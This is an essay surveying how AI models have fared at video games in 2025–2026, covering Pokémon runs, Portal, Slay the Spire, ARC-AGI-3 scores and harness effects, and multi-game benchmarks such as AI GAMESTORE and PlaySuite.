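| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Blue | Finished | 406 hours | Map, and helpers for routes and boulder puzzles |
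| OpenAI o3, 2025 | Red | Finished | 18,184 steps | More help than Claude had |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Red | Finished | 6,470 steps | More help than Claude had |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Stuck in Victory Road | About 200,000 steps | Labels for people and items, saved notes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Red | Stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there | Similar |
| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | Red | Finished | No reliable total | Zoom and saved screenshots added, some hints removed |
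| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | FireRed | Finished | About 50 hours | Screenshots alone |

A step in these runs normally means one turn of the loop. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, the source of the figures for OpenAI's models, instead treats a step as one footstep by the character, but 6,470 footsteps would hardly be enough to walk through the game. Neither steps nor hours are a common measure across runs, because a step can contain one button press or many, and hours depend on how fast the company's servers respond.

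*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* points out that the other companies' models had much more help than Claude. GPT-5's low count is therefore not evidence that it was several times better at the game. Gemini's later runs are more comparable, because its developer gradually removed the aids after criticism of its elaborate harness. By early 2026, Gemini had finished Blue with roughly as much help as Claude had, according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, although it could still write its own pathfinding programs.

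The length of Opus 4.7's run is uncertain. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives about 112,000 steps over several months. But *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, which follows the stream in much more detail, reports that Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in a single building, the Cinnabar Mansion, and gives no total for Opus 4.7. The blog's figure probably belongs to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 had reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, and Opus 4.7 could press more buttons per step, so 112,000 would be surprisingly slow.

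Anthropic reports Fable 5's result first-hand in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, with a time-lapse video of the whole game. Anthropic says the model used only raw screenshots, but doesn't give the hours, steps or number of attempts. The 50-hour figure comes from Planned Obsolescence. It is plausible because Hu's run covered about a tenth of the main story in 6¾ hours, and at that pace the whole game would take about 68 hours. Hu puts a human playthrough at about 25 hours.

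### Why Opus 4.7 finished and Opus 4.6 did not

David Hershey of Anthropic maintained the harness for all the streamed Claude runs, so they are easier to compare with each other than with anyone else's. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in an office tower called Silph Co. It needed a key card from the floor to get further, but it treated items on the ground as worthless and often failed to see them. Opus 4.6 got through the tower much faster. In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches, but Opus 4.6 did not recognise the switches. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach, then was stuck for months.

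Opus 4.7 could see the switches, even without the zoom tool that Hershey had added. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* therefore attributes the win mainly to better vision, along with small gains elsewhere, and does not describe the model as a big leap in intelligence. One viewer disputes the vision explanation in a comment, saying that Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that the switch looked different from the squares around it but dismissed it as decoration. The viewer adds that it once wrote down what a switch looked like and later deleted the note while tidying its files. If that is right, poor reasoning and record-keeping kept Opus 4.6 stuck as much as poor vision did.

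Changes to the harness make it harder to tell how much the model improved. Hershey let Opus 4.7 store screenshots for reference and queue more button presses in one turn, which made it quicker to run away from random fights. He had also removed several aids over time, including a second Claude that watched for loops. Without a run of Opus 4.6 in the newer harness, nobody can separate the effects of the harness from those of the model. Opus 4.7 was also lucky that none of its Pokémon knew Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave and resets the puzzles. Earlier Claude models had used it when stuck and lost their progress.

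### What the models had already read

Fans have documented Pokémon Red in great detail, and models have learned much of that documentation. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that the first Gemini run got much further than an early Claude simply because Gemini had already learned that the way out of one city was behind a tree on its east side. Later Claude models had already learned the broad order of the story, roughly where the cave exits were, and where to find important items.

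Hu found clear evidence in Fable 5's notes on FireRed that the model was using memorised knowledge of Pokémon. At turn 78, it wrote that it would collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in Viridian City and take it back to a professor, although the game didn't mention the parcel until turn 219. It also wrote that its rival was about to choose Charmander, and the rival did so on the next turn. Hu's prompt had explicitly told the model not to rely on such knowledge. An instruction like this can't remove what a model has learned, and even a model that tries to follow it needs some prior knowledge to recognise a dialogue box or a health bar.

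Using this knowledge is fair. Many children played Pokémon with a printed guide beside them, and the wording of the Manifold question doesn't rule out walkthroughs. But a famous game is a poor stand-in for a randomly selected one. If half of a model's skill at Pokémon Red comes from guides, its result will overstate how well it plays a game that few people have written about.

Hu, in *The Brave Wanderer*, tried to measure the difference by giving Fable 5 a fan-made game from January 2026, *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, in which the player joins the villains. Hu considers it essentially absent from the model's training data. The harness and the limit of 2,000 turns were the same as before:

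| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Time taken | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" in the model's own text | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |

By these estimates, the model took a little over twice as long as a person in FireRed and roughly nine to thirteen times as long in the unfamiliar game. It could still read the menus, learn the fighting system and win a rematch by making a plan. It was much worse at finding its way around. At one point it stood in front of a Pokémon Center, a building where the player heals the team, and walked on. Five hours later, a quest sent it to that building. The model wrote the location down correctly but went elsewhere, and in its last notes it was still guessing where the building might be.

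Hu acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The two games have different maps, and the maze in the fan-made game is harder than FireRed's opening villages, so even a model with no prior knowledge of either game would show some of the gap. Each game was also run only once. Hu proposes testing with a copy of FireRed that has the same graphics and rules but a rearranged map, where a model relying on memories of the original would go the wrong way.

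Hu's other runs fit the same explanation but don't establish it. In Pokémon Crystal, Fable 5 failed to cross the first route in 763 turns, including restarts, although it figured out how the ledges work. Hu believes it remembered that game only in outline, but the route may just have been awkward to navigate. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026), the model again showed detailed knowledge from walkthroughs and progressed faster than it had in FireRed, even though its prompt gave less advice on taking notes and pressing buttons.

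### An unpublished game with the navigation supplied

*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) reports much better results in an unfamiliar game. Maniar and Banatt work at Riot Games, the studio behind League of Legends, and wanted an agent that could check whether a player can complete the quests in an unfinished game. Their test game, Dogwood, is a small 3D role-playing game that the studio has never published, so no model can have read a guide to it.

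The agent, called Buddy, receives the instruction "win the game" and no walkthrough. It is an ordinary language model with tools that read the game's internal data. When it chooses to talk to a particular character, the software walks there and opens the conversation, so the model doesn't press keys. It can also write short programs that combine these tools, for example to visit every likely place on the map and stop when a certain enemy appears. In 13 attempts with five different models, Buddy completed all 18 quest milestones 12 times, and the other attempt reached 13. A run with OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna typically cost $0.69.

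Buddy still had to discover whom to speak to, what to fetch and in which order, so its success is good evidence that current models can work out a chain of quests they have never read about. But it did not have to steer or find its way around obstacles, and had little need to interpret pictures. Maniar and Banatt made the character invincible in these runs and let it win every fight instantly, although they describe a separate run with combat. The game was also fairly small. They had another model turn the record of a successful run into a fixed script, which finished the game in 7.6 minutes without calling a language model.

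Fable 5 got lost in Team Rocket Edition, while much cheaper models finished Dogwood. The games are too different for a direct comparison, but the most likely reason for the different results is that Buddy's software worked out where things were from the pictures, which Fable 5 failed to do. A harness like Buddy's might not qualify under the Manifold question, depending on what traders accept as fair input. It would also be hard to build for most commercial games, because outsiders can't easily add tools to them.

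### GPT-6 Astra in Portal

In September 2026, an enthusiast who goes by CozyBlaze reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished Portal. In this 3D puzzle game, the player fires two linked doorways onto walls, floors and ceilings, then walks or falls through one and comes out of the other. Solutions often depend on carrying the speed of a fall through the doorways, so the game requires spatial reasoning and precise actions.

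According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, CozyBlaze connected the model to the game through a modified version of SourcePauseTool, an add-on that freezes the game. While the game was frozen, Astra received screenshots and the character's position, then chose a sequence of inputs. The add-on unfroze the game just long enough to carry them out. Stegmüller's *Nach über 23 Stunden durchgespielt* adds that Astra also received the character's direction of view, that web search was off and that, according to CozyBlaze, nobody entered any commands by hand.

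The position and direction data made aiming easier. If a target appeared 20 degrees to the right of centre, the model could calculate the new heading from its exact current one, then check that it had turned far enough. A person has to do this by eye. The model still had to recognise the target and understand why it should put a doorway there, which is the harder part of Portal.

At OpenAI's list prices, the 24-hour run would have cost $571.18, about 17 cents per tool call, but CozyBlaze played on a $200 subscription.

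The primary evidence is CozyBlaze's own stream recordings and published code. Others can inspect both and repeat the run, which they can't do with Anthropic's unpublished FireRed harness. But this is one successful run, and CozyBlaze says people shouldn't treat it as a benchmark. Portal has been on sale since 2007, and Stegmüller notes that the run doesn't rule out prior knowledge. Turning off web search stops the model from looking up a solution during play, but it doesn't remove walkthroughs from the training data.

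### Jev

Jev finished Pokémon Red in under a week, according to the French site menow.fr, which describes it as an AI made for acting in game environments, not as a chatbot. But when Jev got badly stuck, Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose language model, could suggest a way forward.

This result is best credited to both systems together. Knowing which one made more decisions would not tell us how much each contributed. If Jev pressed 99% of the buttons and Claude solved the ten puzzles that stopped it, Jev would have done nearly all the playing but could not have finished alone. Claude may have contributed much less than that, but only a full record of its interventions would show how much.

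The division of labour is sensible, since a small, fast system can handle walking and routine fights while a slow, expensive model deals with the exceptions. Scott Alexander's definition allows an AI made of several models. It is harder to say that Jev meets it, because its builders designed it for this sort of play, and a run of Red alone cannot show whether the same pair could start an unfamiliar game without further work.

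### Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire, a single-player card game, is a better test of judgement. The player goes through a series of fights, adds a card to the deck after most of them and starts over after a defeat. The cards, enemies and routes change from run to run, so a model can learn general advice from guides but can't memorise a path to the end as it can in Pokémon.

Planned Obsolescence reports results from Agentic STS, a project whose developers had highly optimised the harness for this game. The agent won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty, Ascension 0, and none of 21 runs at Ascension 2. With only ten runs, the first result would fit a true success rate of anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The difference between the two results is still far too large to be chance, since an agent with a 60% chance of winning each run would lose 21 in a row about four times in a billion. Unless the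 model or its settings also changed, the agent had learned to win only with the extra room for error that the lowest difficulty allows. Strong human players win at far higher levels.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, got a better result in its own test, but it used the first Slay the Spire, which players have had years to write about, while the sequel is much newer. The blog Planned Obsolescence says Epoch's score is still far below that of the best human players. It adds that the agents probably got less practice than a person would, and that more practice would probably have helped but not closed the gap.

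Anthropic used the game to test whether a model benefits from notes saved in files. The notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic gives only these ratios, so the rates for reaching the final act could be 15% and 5%, or 60% and 20%. Either way, the result is relevant to the Manifold question's improvement clause, because making good use of notes is a form of in-context learning.

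### Planning and speed

In the Pokémon runs, the models could pursue a goal over thousands of turns and prepare for it. After losing a close fight to its rival at the end of Red, Opus 4.7 bought healing items and applied what it had learned to its next attempt. When its main fighter, Ivysaur, ran short of moves, Fable 5 decided to avoid all fights until it reached the next place to heal.

Their plans are often clumsy, though. When Opus 4.7 had trouble in a dark tunnel, it left to get Flash, a move that lights up caves for human players. This gained it nothing, because the harness already marked the squares it could walk on. It also tended to leave one dungeon for another at the first difficulty, and then had to walk back. Maniar and Banatt note that Fable 5 finished FireRed by raising its first Pokémon to level 79 and using the others mainly to buy time to revive it. This is a legitimate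 way to win, and children do it too, but it takes very little strategy.

None of these runs tested whether the model could decide quickly. Pokémon and Slay the Spire wait for the player by design, and the add-on froze Portal while the model was thinking. The Portal run took 24 hours, but the video lasts about two hours with the thinking time cut out, so the model spent around 22 hours deciding what to do. In the last fight, the player has only a few minutes to destroy the computer that runs the building. If the game had kept running, a five-minute countdown would have left time for about a dozen calls at Astra's average of 26 seconds each.

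A faster model would reduce the problem, and so would a harness that lets small programs keep acting while the model thinks, as AutoPILOT does in browser games. Maniar and Banatt concede that an agent like Lumine, with its specially trained controls, is better suited than Buddy to games where fights depend on fast reactions. CozyBlaze's code for Portal is public, so another developer could test how much the pauses matter by letting the game run while Astra thinks and seeing which of the puzzles it can still solve.

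## Learning an unfamiliar game while playing it

Most games that language models have finished are ones people have written about for years. In a game that nobody has described, a model has to learn during the session, as a person does. The improvement clause in Scott Alexander's definition depends on this ability. In March 2026, the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. By November, several scored above 97%. In a paper from the same year, Julian Togelius and his colleagues argue that current methods are badly suited to learning new games. The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best available test of that argument.

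### What a new player has to find out

Suppose a game opens without any text. The screen shows a blue square, some grey blocks, a yellow tile and a red outline in one corner. The player learns the controls by trying each key and seeing which way the square moves. Moving around reveals some rules: the square stops at grey blocks and turns red when it crosses the yellow tile. The goal is harder to find because it isn't stated on the screen. The outline is red and has the same shape as the square, so the player guesses that the square must enter it while red. Only then can the player plan to cross the yellow tile before going to the corner.

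Even a good plan fails if the player has guessed the goal wrong. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 committed to a wrong sub-goal when it played ARC-AGI-3, although it succeeded on early levels and, unlike its predecessor, interpreted the screen as objects and systems.

Commercial games usually explain their controls and mark the next objective, but they have far more rules, and their overall aim can be vague. Popular Science gives the example of Red Dead Redemption, where each mission has a clear end but the overall aim is to live as a morally troubled outlaw.

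### Learning with fixed weights

In-context learning is possible because each output of a language model depends on the text and pictures it has been given. The simplest method is to try an action, compare the screen before and after, write down the conclusion and reread it on later turns. One observation can be enough, as with Fable 5's note about ledges in Pokémon FireRed.

A more powerful method is to write the rules as a program. The agent records what happens after each action, then writes a program that predicts the next position from the current position and an action. It tests the program against everything it has recorded. Suppose the first version contains the rule "the yellow tile turns the square red", but the record shows a red square crossing the tile and turning blue. The prediction fails, so the agent changes the rule to "the yellow tile switches the colour". Once the program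 reproduces the whole record, the agent can use the program to search for a sequence of moves that leads to the suspected goal. It then plays those moves in the real game and stops if the screen differs from the prediction.

A program could also reproduce the record by listing every move so far, but it couldn't predict what would happen in a new position. The agent therefore needs a short program that covers many cases. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) treats the runnable model, the preference for simplicity and the checking as separate parts of this method. *Schema* (2026) presents another agent that works out unknown environments by writing programs. The method doesn't require a giant model. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first milestone prize in its open-source competition to Tufa Labs' The Duck, which uses a small open model to tackle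 each game as an interactive coding problem.

Programs like these do the same job as the forward models in the GVGAI competition, but the agent has to write them itself. A language model can do this with far less play than MuZero needed to learn its models, because it already has concepts such as walls and switches and only has to find out which apply.

The alternative is to update the network's weights during play. StochasticGoose, also by Tufa Labs, won a preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 in 2025 with a score of 12.58%. It used reinforcement learning to train a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, so it wasted fewer moves. Weight updates can also work with very little data. In 2024, training on the few examples in each test puzzle raised the best score on the private set of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, to 53.5%.

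An agent that learns by updating its weights doesn't have to keep rereading what it has learned. This method also suits skills that are hard to put into words, such as timing a jump. But each update usually changes the network only a little, and it can damage other skills. A written rule takes effect on the next turn, but it is lost if the harness deletes it. The language models tested on ARC-AGI-3 rely on written rules and remembered history, so their results are weak evidence of how quickly a model can improve its timing or aim.

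### The argument that current methods can't do this

Togelius and his colleagues argue by elimination. They consider three families of methods and find that each lacks something a new game requires.

**Reinforcement learning overfits.** Even a small visual change can make a trained agent fail, as NYU notes in its account of the paper. One reason is that training reinforces any link between picture and action that earns points. If every dangerous object in a game is red, the network can learn to avoid red things without learning anything about danger. Its weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can't adjust when red things are harmless in the next game. If training continues there, the agent starts with behavior suited to the old game. This is why an agent that has mastered one game so often fails to learn another. This explanation applies to networks trained on a single game, but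 less so to agents such as SIMA 2, which trained on several games and had some success in new ones.

**Planning needs a fast simulator.** Chess programs plan with a perfect copy of the game, but most modern video games offer no copy that runs fast enough. An agent that writes its own program of the rules avoids this problem, at least in games simple enough to describe in code. The lack of a fast copy was a good reason to doubt that planning would spread to commercial games, but that doubt assumed someone else had to supply the simulator.

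**Language models almost always fail at games they haven't seen.** The paper, as quoted by Popular Science, calls the result of trying one "almost certain failure". When language models succeed at well-known games, Togelius and his colleagues credit elaborate software built for the particular game, and note that performance drops sharply without it. NYU attributes the weakness to training data that is mostly text, with few sequences of game states and actions, and to the lack of any way to build up knowledge over a long session.

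From these premises the paper concludes that general game playing would probably require new architectures and new ways of learning. It makes an exception for programming, which it describes as a kind of game with clear rules and quick feedback that AI has mastered through extensive training. That exception weakens the argument, because an agent can turn learning an unfamiliar game into a coding task by writing a program that models the game and testing it against what happens in play.

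The comparison of 37 hours of machine play with under ten human hours is weak support for any of this. Popular Science attributes the machine figure, four million key presses by a curiosity-driven agent, only to "past studies", and it names no source for the human figure. Four million presses in 37 hours is

4,000,000 / (37 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 30 presses per second

so the 37 hours looks like a conversion from a count of inputs at 30 per second. NYU gives a different human figure, saying that a skilled person may need "perhaps tens of hours" to learn a new game, and by that standard 37 hours would be about human speed. The Atari results are much better evidence of slow learning, since agents there commonly practised hundreds of times longer than the human tester.

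### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 tests the third premise fairly directly. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, describes setting up a small studio to make games unlike any existing ones. The games contain no words, numbers, familiar symbols or conventions such as green for "go". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and nothing moves until the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can use some or all of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell.

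Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy, wordless tutorial, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may fail many of them. Ten members of the public tried each game for up to 30 minutes, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the foundation's selection rule makes an average well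 below 100% quite likely.

The score depends on how many actions a player uses on first contact. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes roughly the middle one as the baseline. The level score is

(baseline actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 1 for agents that beat the baseline. Later levels count for more: level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, and level 5 has five times the weight. Here is an invented example with five levels:

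| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 |

The score for the game is the weighted average:

(1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1.00 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 5.5 / 15 ≈ 37%

The agent finished four of the five levels and never needed more than twice as many actions as the human, yet it scores only 37%. The foundation uses squaring to penalise agents that try everything until something works. To save money, it also stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as the human on a level.

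ARC-AGI-3 is much stricter about speed than the Manifold question, which allows an agent to improve about ten times more slowly than a person. An agent that needed ten times as many actions as a human on every level would reach the action limit each time and score zero. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an agent would fail Alexander's improvement clause, though a high score is strong evidence of fast learning in games of this kind.

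### From 0.50% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any model, 0.50%. Even an agent that finished every level just inside the action limit would have scored about 4%, so Opus 4.6 must have left nearly all the levels unfinished. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examines 160 replays, reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May. The contrast supports Togelius and his colleagues, since months of success in a famous game accompanied almost complete failure in unfamiliar ones.

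That changed within a few months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard, original prompt |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard, new prompt |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
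| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The first rows aren't perfectly comparable with the later ones, because in June ARC Prize changed the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward and did not retest the earlier models. But that change could hardly account for a rise from 1.5% to 62.7% under the new prompt. The July figure for Opus 5 may be a little low, because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the testers had time for only one of the model's reasoning settings.

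The figures from October onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to the Provider Adapter figure of 99.9%, so the newer scores probably come from similar harnesses and should be compared with that figure. Claude Fable 5.2 is the first Fable model with a score. ARC Prize had declined to run its private games on Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms would have let it keep the questions, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains.

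Some strong models still do poorly at learning unfamiliar games. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but 5.81% on the games, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games.

### Why one model has two scores

GPT-6 Astra played the private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long, a process OpenAI calls *compaction*.

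A harness that discards a model's reasoning between turns loses useful information, because the model usually works out more than it writes in its notes. It might reason at length that the yellow tile switches the colour, then note only "go to the corner". On the next turn, it has to work out the rule again, or it abandons the plan because it no longer has the reason for going there.

In July, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

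With Astra, the effect was even larger in percentage points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best run without the adapter scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, while a run with it scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than its best result without it. There is little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of that gain presumably came from better handling of the history.

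TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. But the 99.9% is more relevant to the Manifold question, which is about what an AI can do once programmers have connected it to a game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet similarly accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers and weren't developed for the benchmark, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

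A harness designed with knowledge of the benchmark can greatly raise a model's score. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, which let it run Python code on its own history. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation takes this as evidence that harnesses developed on a few known games don't help with new ones. But the first result also shows that Opus 4.6 could already solve at least one such game with the right harness, so the scores from March understate what the models of that time could learn.

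### What the results do to the argument

By September 2026, Astra was playing unfamiliar games well without software built for any of them, which contradicts the third premise for small turn-based games. Its notes resemble the rule programs described earlier. It invented a shorthand for each game to record which control moved which object and to list the next steps in order, as in "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote a route finder for a maze game, then added programs for combat and moving patrols as it met them. Another program checked its predictions against the screen. The second premise therefore also looks too strong for these games, because the model wrote the simulator it needed.

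With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood a game's mechanics, it usually needed about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more, even after it learned to solve the games.

It is harder to say how much of this is general learning ability, because a company could generate thousands of similar grid games and train a model on them. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used the correct number for each colour in a puzzle without being given the code. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones, which limits how much direct imitation can help, but a model could still benefit from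 broad practice at discovering the rules of grid games.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 showed smaller gains on a private benchmark of puzzles in the style of the game The Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, which raised the possibility that it was trained for games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Such training wouldn't disqualify a model under the Manifold question, which bans practice on the game itself, but it would make success in other genres less likely.

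### From small grids to commercial games

ARC-AGI-3 is harder than a commercial game in one respect. A person who starts a new shooter gets a tutorial and can usually assume that the mouse aims the gun. Togelius and his colleagues stress how much designers rely on such common sense. Most of it doesn't apply in ARC-AGI-3, so a model that can discover the goals of these games without any text should often be able to identify the goal of a game that states it.

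In most other respects, the grids are much easier. OpenAI's test gave the model each frame as text, so it did not have to interpret a 3D scene. There are at most seven kinds of action, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the game does not advance until the model acts. In the foundation's human tests, the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. Twenty hours into a long commercial game, an agent has to use what it learned in the first hour, possibly after several rounds of compaction. ARC Prize says the benchmark has a tightly bounded format and is not proof of human-level general intelligence.

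The results apply most directly to turn-based games with clear rules, such as puzzle games, card games and some strategy games. OpenAI cites an example from a commercial game of this kind, a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training data ended. This is only one success, in the sequel to a well-documented game, but it counts against "almost certain failure".

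These results show only part of what an agent needs to play a shooter or a flight simulator. A model may work out from a few experiments that pulling back the stick raises the nose, then crash because it corrects the plane only once every 20 seconds. The long-game agents have the opposite problem. Lumine 2 can aim and drive, but its developers name in-context learning and memory as its main weaknesses. No published result yet combines Astra's speed at working out rules with Lumine 2's speed at the controls. Building such a system looks more like an engineering problem than it did in early 2026, when neither part worked well. But it may be hard to get a fast network to use a slow model's conclusions.

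### Hours, actions or computation

Astra needs fewer actions than people do, but whether it learns faster depends on the unit of measurement. Togelius and his colleagues use playing time, which is what a person spends on a new game. This is also the natural reading of Alexander's definition. But a harness can stop the game's clock while the model thinks. In Hu's Pokémon session with Fable 5, hours passed in the real world but only minutes on the game's clock. Real time depends heavily on the speed of Anthropic's servers, and game time excludes the model's thinking time.

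The ARC Prize Foundation counts actions because they measure how much experience a player needed, whether the player is a human or a machine. An agent that tries everything scores badly, even if it does so in a second. The count also helps separate learning a level from completing it. If someone who knows a level needs 30 actions and a good first-time player needs 50, the first-time player used about 20 actions to learn how the level works.

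Counting an agent's actions in a game ignores how much it computes before each one. An agent can test ten thousand moves in its own program before it makes one in the game. Ignoring this seems fair in a puzzle, where people also think before they move, but it hides a serious weakness in games that keep running while the agent thinks. In real-time play, the action count also mostly measures playing time. Lumine 2 sends 30 inputs a second whatever it is doing, so its total doesn't show how well it learned.

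Planned Obsolescence argues for computation as the fairest comparison. It puts a ten-year-old's brain at roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second and a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. On those figures, one second of the child's play equals

10¹⁵ / (4 × 10¹¹) = 2,500 tokens

Fable 5 took about 12 seconds per turn in Hu's run, so it could process up to 30,000 tokens per turn without using more computation than the child. The blog concludes that Claude learned Pokémon significantly more efficiently than a child would.

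That conclusion depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much a brain computes. It also leaves out the computation used to train the model. That is defensible, because it leaves out the child's earlier years too, and Popular Science points out that people bring years of experience with objects to every new game. But the two omissions are probably very different in size.

Astra was much more expensive than the human testers, however. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. That last comparison favors the human, because OpenAI's price covers hardware and profit as well as power.

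Alexander's definition is about how quickly a player improves with practice, so experience in the game is a better measure than computation or cost. Those are useful for judging how efficient a learning method is, or whether anyone would pay for it. Actions are a good unit of experience in turn-based games, while hours of unpaused game time are better for shooters and flight simulators.

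## Benchmarks that test many games at once

ARC-AGI-3 measures how fast a model learns small grid games, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model can play shooters, racing games or long simulations. Multi-game benchmarks are meant to cover that variety. A team collects a set of games, connects the same models to all of them and combines the results into one score. Results on the benchmarks published in 2026 vary widely. The best model on one scored less than a tenth of what a typical person scores, while a later model completed over 80% of the tasks on another. Models improved during the year, but much of the difference comes from choices the teams made when setting up the benchmarks.

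### Picking the games

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) started with games people play. They took 7,500 entries from Apple's top-100 charts, covering five categories in 15 countries, and added 500 independent games from Steam. They kept popular games with high ratings and used a language model to score how suitable each was for a benchmark, which left 100 games.

A suitable game had to be playable within a few minutes, work as simple browser code, produce a numerical score and require no specialist knowledge of the kind needed for poker. These conditions are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude nearly all games like Cyberpunk 2077 or flight simulators. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that most of their games are casual.

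The researchers couldn't redistribute the original games for copyright reasons, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new version of each, then played it and asked for fixes. This took about 30 minutes per game. A model that has read about an original could still benefit, because the new version plays similarly. People who compared clips gave the new versions 85.6 for similarity of mechanics to their originals, against 16.8 for unrelated games. The team published only ten of the games and kept the rest private.

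PlaySuite, a benchmark from October 2026, is much larger. Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (*A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, 2026) started with 1.7 million games on itch.io, a website where hobbyists and small studios share their work. They kept free, finished games with reasonable ratings that run in a browser or on Linux. After more checks, they used 5,630, plus 104 from PyWeek, a contest for games written in Python. Few people write walkthroughs for such games, so memorised guides should help less than they do in Pokémon. But the games' web pages are public, and the team can't rule out that models trained on them.

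The team also dropped 225 games from the sample because its software couldn't freeze them reliably, 72 because dragging the mouse was the only listed control, and 25 because they need several players.

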